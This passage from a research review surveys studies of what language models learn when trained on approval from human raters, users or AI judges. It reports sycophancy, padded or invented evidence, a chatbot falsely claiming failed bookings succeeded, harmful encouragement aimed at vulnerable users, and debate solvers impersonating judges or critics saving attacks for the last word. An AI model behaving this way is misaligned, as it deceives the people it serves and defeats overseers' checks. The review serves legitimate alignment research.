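In a later experiment, the model argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident about, with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who had not learned whether earlier advice was right, those who talked with the model switched to the wrong answer 38 to 48% of the time. Those who only saw a one-line message naming the wrong answer switched 16 to 19% of the time. The arguments therefore caused much of the switching, even though they supported a false answer. True answers seem to have the smallest advantage over false ones on questions that supervisors know little about, which are the questions they most need help with.

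### When more evidence should persuade

Being swayed by many claims may not be a bias. True and relevant evidence should change a judge's mind, and more of it should change it further. If one answer comes with ten sound reasons and the other with two, the judge should take that difference into account.

An arguer can mislead a judge by selecting its evidence. Suppose there are a great many facts about a question, all equally informative. If the answer is "yes", 60% of them point towards yes, and if it is "no", only 40% do. A judge who sees 20 facts drawn at random, all pointing to yes, should multiply the odds of yes by 1.5 for each fact, or about 3,300 in total. But an arguer told to defend yes could find 20 such facts whichever answer was right, so they should leave the judge's odds unchanged. A judge who treats the arguer's list as a random sample will be almost certain of whatever the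 arguer was defending.

So the same 37 claims can be good evidence from one source and almost worthless from another. A judge can learn from the number of claims only if it would have been smaller had the answer been wrong. A human expert who has to look everything up may well find less to say for a false answer. But if a language model can produce supporting claims for either side, and invent them when it runs out, the number no longer depends on whether the answer is right. Some real facts are more informative than others, and a judge can still learn from a decisive one, but only by evaluating the facts one at a time, which is harder when there are many.

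Checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than half an hour, while the Gemini rater in the Guardian's investigation had 15 minutes for a whole task. A rater could check only a sample, but if a fifth of the claims are false, checking five at random will miss every false one about a third of the time. Finding a false claim would not prove that the arguer is defending the wrong answer, because models also make false claims when they defend the right one. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its claims were false, which would be one or two in 37.

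An arguer can therefore gain from making more claims even if judges don't count them. Each extra claim takes almost no effort to write, may be the one that convinces the judge, and is unlikely to hurt the arguer if it is false. A developer could check claims automatically and deduct reward for false ones. That would remove invented statistics, but the arguer would still gain from choosing true facts that mislead.

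## What do models learn when they are trained on people's approval?

Making more claims usually means writing more, and models write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers noticed this early but mostly attributed it to a quirk of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether length itself was raising the models' reward.

### Longer answers

They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: people's ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on the technical question site Stack Exchange, and machine-made preferences between chatbot replies. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones, and from 59 to 94 in the chatbot replies.

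Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out what had improved besides length. On the general questions, these answers scored hardly any better after training, and this improvement made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. The share was 27% for the chatbot replies and 53% for the technical answers, which started close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

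They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On the general questions, language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. On the chatbot replies, the length formula did slightly better than RLHF (64% against 63%). Any preference these simulated raters have for length can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on the general questions and 52% on the chatbot replies, even though those answers were longer. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach its target length by being more descriptive.

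As with jargon, the raters' slight preference for length became a strong one in the models trained on their choices. In all three datasets the longer answer won only a little more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the general-question data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would score 50%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length.

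Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using short correct answers, short wrong answers and correct answers padded to nearly three times the length. An older reward model did no better than chance at telling short correct answers from short wrong ones, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, so an arguer trained against one of them might learn to be terse.

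The direction of the length bias also depends on the material. On a broad set of chatbot answers, one of those newer models still tended to score longer answers somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for the older model), though longer answers may often have been better. The researchers reduced the bias by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones and removing it. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had done little to lower accuracy there.

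A preference for length is consistent with the experiments in which people responded to more arguments and longer explanations. But the newer reward models show that an arguer may face a length bias that differs from that of its original raters, or is even the opposite.

### Formatting, style and certainty

The evidence on formatting comes more from studies of judges than from comparisons of models before and after training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters prefer lists. This preference is stronger than most persuasion effects would produce, though part of it may be deserved, since a list can make instructions easier to follow.

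Reward models also respond to style in a way that raters may not have intended. *One Bias After Another* measured how probable an answer was under each of ten language models, relative to the other models, and tested whether this correlated with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. A reward model may be learning the style of the models that wrote its training examples. This resembles raters' preference for typical text, except that the text only has to be familiar to the reward model.

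All five reward models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding those words to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This matches the confidence heuristic in people and is a stronger reason than word counts to expect approval training to remove hedges. The researchers reduced this bias the same way they reduced length bias. Afterwards, the reward models preferred hedged answers mainly on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want.

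### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it and criticised it more when the user said they disliked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked.

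To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the human preference data that Anthropic used in training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Even the strongest features changed an answer's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points, about the size of a typical persuasion effect.

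Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people would pick a convincing answer that confirmed a false belief over one that corrected it. For each of 266 misconceptions, they generated up to 4,096 agreeing answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

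Those crowd workers did not hold the beliefs in question, so they had no reason to enjoy seeing them confirmed. But they had no internet access and probably found some of the false answers convincing. Sycophancy can therefore earn reward either because a user likes agreement or because an independent rater fails to notice that the user and the answer are wrong.

Optimizing for the resulting reward increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistants less often accepted users' wrong answers or attributed poems to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes became more common. Both were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

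In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitation of example conversations as well as training on preferences, so the result does not show that raters' preferences alone cause the behaviour. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about when the behaviour appears.

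Recent reward models still favour agreement. *One Bias After Another* selected questions that each reward model answered correctly without a user's suggestion, then added one. The table shows how often the reward model chose the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
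| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best one tested abandoned a correct answer in nearly a quarter of cases. The method that reduced length bias did not work here, because making the reward models agree less with mistaken users also made them agree less with users who were right. That makes sense, since agreeing with users is often correct in ordinary conversation.

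Most of these tests count changes in a model's answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticize researchers for not measuring how people perceive the responses. Perception matters for predicting reward because users who notice flattery may not like it, and people showed no clear preference for sycophancy in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs.

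### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Many users noticed the updated model's flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

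The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made things worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company called its later explanation an early assessment, and it is not possible to tell from the update how much each change contributed.

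OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was positive. Its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. A trial that measures users' approval is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well.

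### Training that misled human judges

People can notice a flattering tone, but RLHF might also teach models to make wrong answers look right. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this with human judges. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem.

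For the questions, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. This reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

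The judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering or computer science students with Python experience. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

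| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were wrong | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The judges' false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on the programs, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

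In the Chatbot Arena version, the judges' error rate rose by 7.4 points, which greater leniency alone doesn't explain. The model was right about half the time before and after training, so if judges had become equally more willing to accept right and wrong answers, the extra correct verdicts would have roughly offset the extra mistakes. The judges didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

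The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for its choice, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even judges who checked the evidence. Some of its arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect.

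After training, the programming model used fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made its programs harder to read. Judges relied instead on writing three to five tests, and the model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

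These habits closely match the effects that looked most exploitable in the human evidence, namely many claims that judges can't check and arguments whose flaws they can't find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled judges far less often, so the flaws in the reward seem to matter.

### What was wrong with the experiment

The size of these effects is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the study and found problems in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2025).

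The training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and in about 86 to 88% of cases it was not. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. It had settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

During training, both reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check its quotations. Earlier human judges of such arguments hadn't read the whole passage either, but they had other help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which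 may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern in the Chatbot Arena version, where the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. After these changes, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

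They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they kept the new model and prompts and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the score rose. Changing the model or the prompts was therefore enough to remove the decline in accuracy, which makes the original result look fragile. The model was still reward hacking, though, because its score rose while accuracy stayed close to chance.

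Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed with the December 2025 version of the critique. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, and that they regard a flawed reward model as part of the experiment. They withheld the passage because a person with limited time can't check a long document for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that companies with less computing power may still do this. They accept that people can disagree about what counts as intended deception.

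Their defence justifies hiding the passage from the reward model more convincingly than hiding it from the arguer. A rater with three minutes does miss most of a long passage, and a reward model without the passage is an exaggerated version of that rater. Hiding the passage from the arguer only prevents the arguer from earning reward honestly, and does not represent any weakness in a human judge. The published paper also described its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention either restriction.

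In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. After training, the repaired model gets 28% of answers wrong. If people still accepted 70% of those wrong answers, they would be misled on about 20% of all questions, compared with about 35% for the original trained model. Before training, the repaired model would have misled them on about 24%, assuming they accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers. Training could therefore make each error more persuasive and still mislead people less often overall.

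Human judges did accept this model's wrong answers more often after training, and the critics found no fault in those measurements. The study therefore shows what can happen when the arguer can't find the answer and its judge can't check it, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the same result. Supervisors may one day face questions like that without any bug in the code. The critics themselves think the risk is plausible for future models, and note that training on users' feedback has already had such effects in products.

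### Raters and users

Paid raters usually follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions, while users rate answers to their own questions, often with a single tap and only if they choose to. Companies have good reason to want user feedback, since it is free, plentiful and closer to what their customers care about.

Meta has tried training its own chatbot on users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to "Love" reactions, hearts that users could add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand received one. They combined the predicted chance of a heart with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with a model that got no reward for hearts, a small weight on them raised the rate of Love reactions by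 9.7% and a larger weight by 28%.

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores also fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The reward model penalised justified refusals too, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. When Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, the model began adding repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often sent a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to sound as if the conversation were ending. These results don't show that the model misled anyone about facts, which the experiment did not test directly.

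*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why users might be easier to mislead than paid raters. A model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so the model can adapt to each one. The difference is smaller when paid raters chat with the model themselves.

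They tested this with simulated users, played by language models, in four situations. In the most realistic one, a chatbot's booking tool had failed. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and gave good ratings when they got it. The chatbot learned to encourage them, although it had started as a safety-trained Llama model that almost never did so.

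The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it. If such encouragement raises the reward by one point with those users and lowers it by one point with everyone else, offering it to all users lowers the average reward by 0.96 points, so training should remove the habit if the model can't tell users apart. But if it can recognise the 2%, it can encourage only them, gaining a point with each and losing nothing with the others. In the experiment, the model encouraged the vulnerable users and behaved well with the rest, so standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

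The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but began talking users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

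The simulation shows that a model can find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward harmful encouragement, because the researchers programmed that preference into the simulated users. Meta's trial and the GPT-4o update involved real people, and the documented changes were mainly in warmth, agreement and emotional validation. None of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of feedback, so the claim that users create stronger incentives to mislead depends on the argument about targeting, supported by simulations and by what happened in two products.

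### Flattery as a persuasion effect

Most message features studied in the psychological literature on persuasion, such as length and confidence, are the same for every reader. Agreement varies by reader, because the same answer agrees with one user and contradicts another. Persuasion experiments also tend to overlook agreement because they measure how far a message changes people's opinions, whereas a sycophantic answer gains approval by leaving its reader's opinion unchanged.

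The persuasion effect closest to flattery is that of a likable speaker. In Chaiken's experiment, a likable speaker swayed only the students who had less reason to think the topic through, which suggests that flattery should work best on a judge with little at stake. Giving a thumbs-up takes little effort and has no consequences that the user can see, so flattery should work well on users who rate responses this way.

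The false booking confirmation doesn't depend on a psychological bias. A sensible person who couldn't see the booking system would also be pleased to hear that the ticket was booked. Showing users what the chatbot actually did would prevent this deception, but it would not help with flattery. Flattery is less of a problem when the rater is someone other than the user and has no opinion at stake. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers were in that position, and a well-written false answer could still win them over.

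## What do debaters learn when they are trained against a judge?

An opponent might have warned those crowd workers about the false answers. But an opponent is also rewarded for convincing the judge, so training can teach it tricks too. Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment shows both the benefit and the problem.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

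One round of training went like this:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.
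5. The algorithm updates the model on its work in both roles.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic, and another rewarded only for correct answers. In the main runs with and without a critic, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without one. The judge's verdicts also became less and less accurate without a critic, but with one their accuracy stayed about the same for much longer.

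Keeping the accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer would use a judge on tasks without known answers, and so couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

In this comparison, the solver changed more slowly, which could have delayed some of the reward hacking even if the critic had been useless. To keep training with two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

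### What the solver learned on its own

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

One of the sample transcripts concerns a secretary who always types the top letter in a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed the eighth. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives $2^7 = 128$ combinations. The solver gave 128 as its answer because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive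 later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The solver gave a wrong answer, 128, and followed it with a long series of approving remarks, including "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the prompt, although this version had no critic. The judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted the answer.

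As training went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, so something in the solutions must have led it to check less.

The researchers also repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. A solver rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while a solver rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. Their explanation is that a judge makes similar errors on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. A trick learned on a few problems may therefore work on many others.

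The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge was asked to pick the better of two solutions than when it saw only one, because its picks depended on things other than correctness. Ordinary RLHF usually relies on this kind of comparison.

### What the critic learned

The critic's usual instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but the reward overrode these instructions, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. It behaved the same way when told to argue against the solution whether or not it was correct.

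Many of the critic's objections were legitimate, such as that the solver had skipped a step. Others were quibbles, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The judge often saw through the quibbles, and they seldom won a majority of its verdicts. In one transcript, the solver correctly found both solutions to an equation with logarithms. The critic called the answer wrong because of how the solver had handled a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

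In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the critic's output used bold type and capitals, and included demands that the judge reject solutions for containing a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They regard this as reward hacking.

In early trials with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for long text. A solver can learn only from differences in reward. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong ones get about the same reward, and any remaining reward may have little to do with correctness.

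They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge who is weaker than the solver, in which case the limit removes useful criticism along with the padding.

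The critic also benefits from going second. It can tailor its objection to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any objection. Kenton and colleagues accept this imbalance because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth, and they don't mind if it lies, as long as the solver improves. The critic's tricks matter more if people will read its critiques.

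An inability to recognise errors doesn't fully explain the critic's behaviour. In a separate experiment where its reward was based on the correct answers, the critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

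A weaker judge encouraged cruder tactics. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level seen with the normal judge and no reply, but the solver's replies also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

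In the same experiment, the researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Encouragingly, training overrode this instruction too, and these solvers ended up about as accurate as the others at their peak. Winning was apparently easier with a correct solution than with a deliberate error, at least on problems the model could learn to solve.

### When the critic keeps the last word

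Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, which trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on easier competition problems. The solver in that experiment also became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, the solver did better with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them.

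In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A speaker with the last word can benefit from saving a doubtful claim until then, and the critic learned to do this in training without being told to.

The solver could keep improving because a correct solution only has to earn more reward on average than a wrong one. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, being right still doubles the expected reward. Accuracy collapses only when that difference disappears. A critic can therefore mislead its judge into rejecting most correct solutions while the solver it trains gets better.

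Two differences may explain why this judge's verdicts deteriorated when Google DeepMind's did not. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind limits. The Qwen model also solved most of the problems before training began, so a critic that had to object to everything would mostly object to correct work. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the deterioration may also be partly due to chance.

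### Choosing the best critique instead of training

A 2026 study by the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* selection to find out which part of a debate accounts for its effect. For each of 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both picked the candidate that did best with a weaker judge.

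On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate, and adding a critic stopped this. But choosing the strongest critique, rather than an average one from a model told only to find flaws, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's result. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. The strength of optimisation probably explains much of the difference. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives a solver much less opportunity to get around a fixed critic than a long training run does. Selection also treats each question separately, so the solver cannot develop a habit that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that it may miss "universal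 judge-hacking" for this reason. Its estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

Stronger critiques did help on some programming problems, where the critic could find an input that made the program fail. One program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. The judge was 59% confident in the program after a weak critique and 0% confident after a stronger one, which used the example of a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row. The program's formula gives 6 steps for this walk, and the critic said the right answer was 4.

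The right answer is 5, since the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but the calculation that convinced the judge was also wrong. Rewarding a critic only for the verdict gives it no incentive to get such a number right if the judge doesn't check it.

### Earlier debates about hidden stories

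Two earlier projects used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and software checked the quotations against the story. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so one of them always argued for a wrong answer.

In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, models based on Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the other side's. In initial experiments with a fixed judge, the debater learned to open arguments for wrong answers with a stock claim that the other answer might appear correct "at first glance" but that a closer look favoured its own. This stopped being a problem when the researchers began training the judge on correct answers alongside the debater. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions stayed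 at about 67%. However, judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came closer to training debaters against people. They trained a version of GPT-4 Turbo to imitate human verdicts on earlier debates and consultancies, and used it as the judge. They trained the judge partly because the original GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A consultant trained against the original model would therefore have had little to learn.

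The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each gave an opening speech, read the other's, and then gave a second speech at the same time as its opponent, so neither had the last word. A debater's reward for a speech was the judge's confidence in its side at the end of the debate. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

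Debaters lost most of their advantage over a lone consultant when the judge read two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer, so seeing both cases mattered a good deal even when neither side replied to the other. The debaters' replies could also be formulaic. In one debate printed in the paper, about why a family is travelling through space, both second speeches begin by claiming that the opponent's argument "is based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words, which doesn't help the judge choose between them.

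The table shows some of the differences between the five experiments.

| Arguer | Task | Judge | Who replies to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Hard mathematics | Smaller Gemini model, fixed | Critic replies to solver |
| Qwen3-30B | Easier mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B, fixed | Critic replies to solver and may speak last |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, selection only | Programs, puzzles and proofs | Several open models, fixed | Critic replies to solver, who may reply |
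| Llama 3 8B | Hidden stories | GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, then fixed | Both sides reply at the same time |
| Claude 2 | Hidden stories | Claude 2 model, later trained as well | Nobody |

The story debates made the worst tricks harder to use. The critic facing Google DeepMind's weakened judge could invent quotations, but in a story debate, software would have exposed them. The debaters also had equal roles, so neither could win simply by objecting to everything. A judge that keeps learning can stop rewarding a stock phrase, but its developer needs correct answers to train it on, and these are missing for the questions debate is supposed to help with.

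The measures differ too. The story experiments counted the judge's correct verdicts, while the other three counted the solver's correct answers. The Qwen results show that one measure can fall while the other rises.

### Would the same tricks work on people?

Language models used as judges learn some human preferences in training, so a trick that works on them might also work on people. Writing longer arguments is the best candidate. Longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them spot the wrong ones, and reward models fitted to people's choices favored length more strongly than the people did. A critic trained against human judges would therefore probably learn to write more, though it might gain less from this than it did with Gemini.

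Capitals and claims of catastrophic flaws seem less likely to persuade human judges. Intense language has almost no effect on human readers on average, and mock jurors trusted moderately confident experts most. A person might be impressed by the first claim of a catastrophic flaw but tire of such claims by the tenth. A fixed model judge starts each problem with no memory of the last, so repeating the claim across problems doesn't weaken its effect.

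Impersonating the judge exploits a weakness that people mostly lack. A language model receives its instructions, the solution and the critique as one stream of text, and may not keep track of who wrote which part. A human judge who reads "The judge is convinced" in a solution knows they didn't say that.

Invented quotations are more worrying, because they deceive anyone who can't check the source. Wen and colleagues' human judges accepted similar false evidence. People also have weaknesses that these experiments could not reveal. They get tired, may have only three minutes to decide, and may already hold an opinion on the question. They also won't write 3,000 words of careful reasoning about each solution, as the Gemini judge did at first.

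The experiments are therefore evidence that debaters find a judge's weaknesses through training, but weaker evidence of which weaknesses they would find in people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it. Human judges are not entirely fixed. They differ from one another and can learn from experience, so a trick would have to work on most of them and keep working as they learn.

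### Training against human judges

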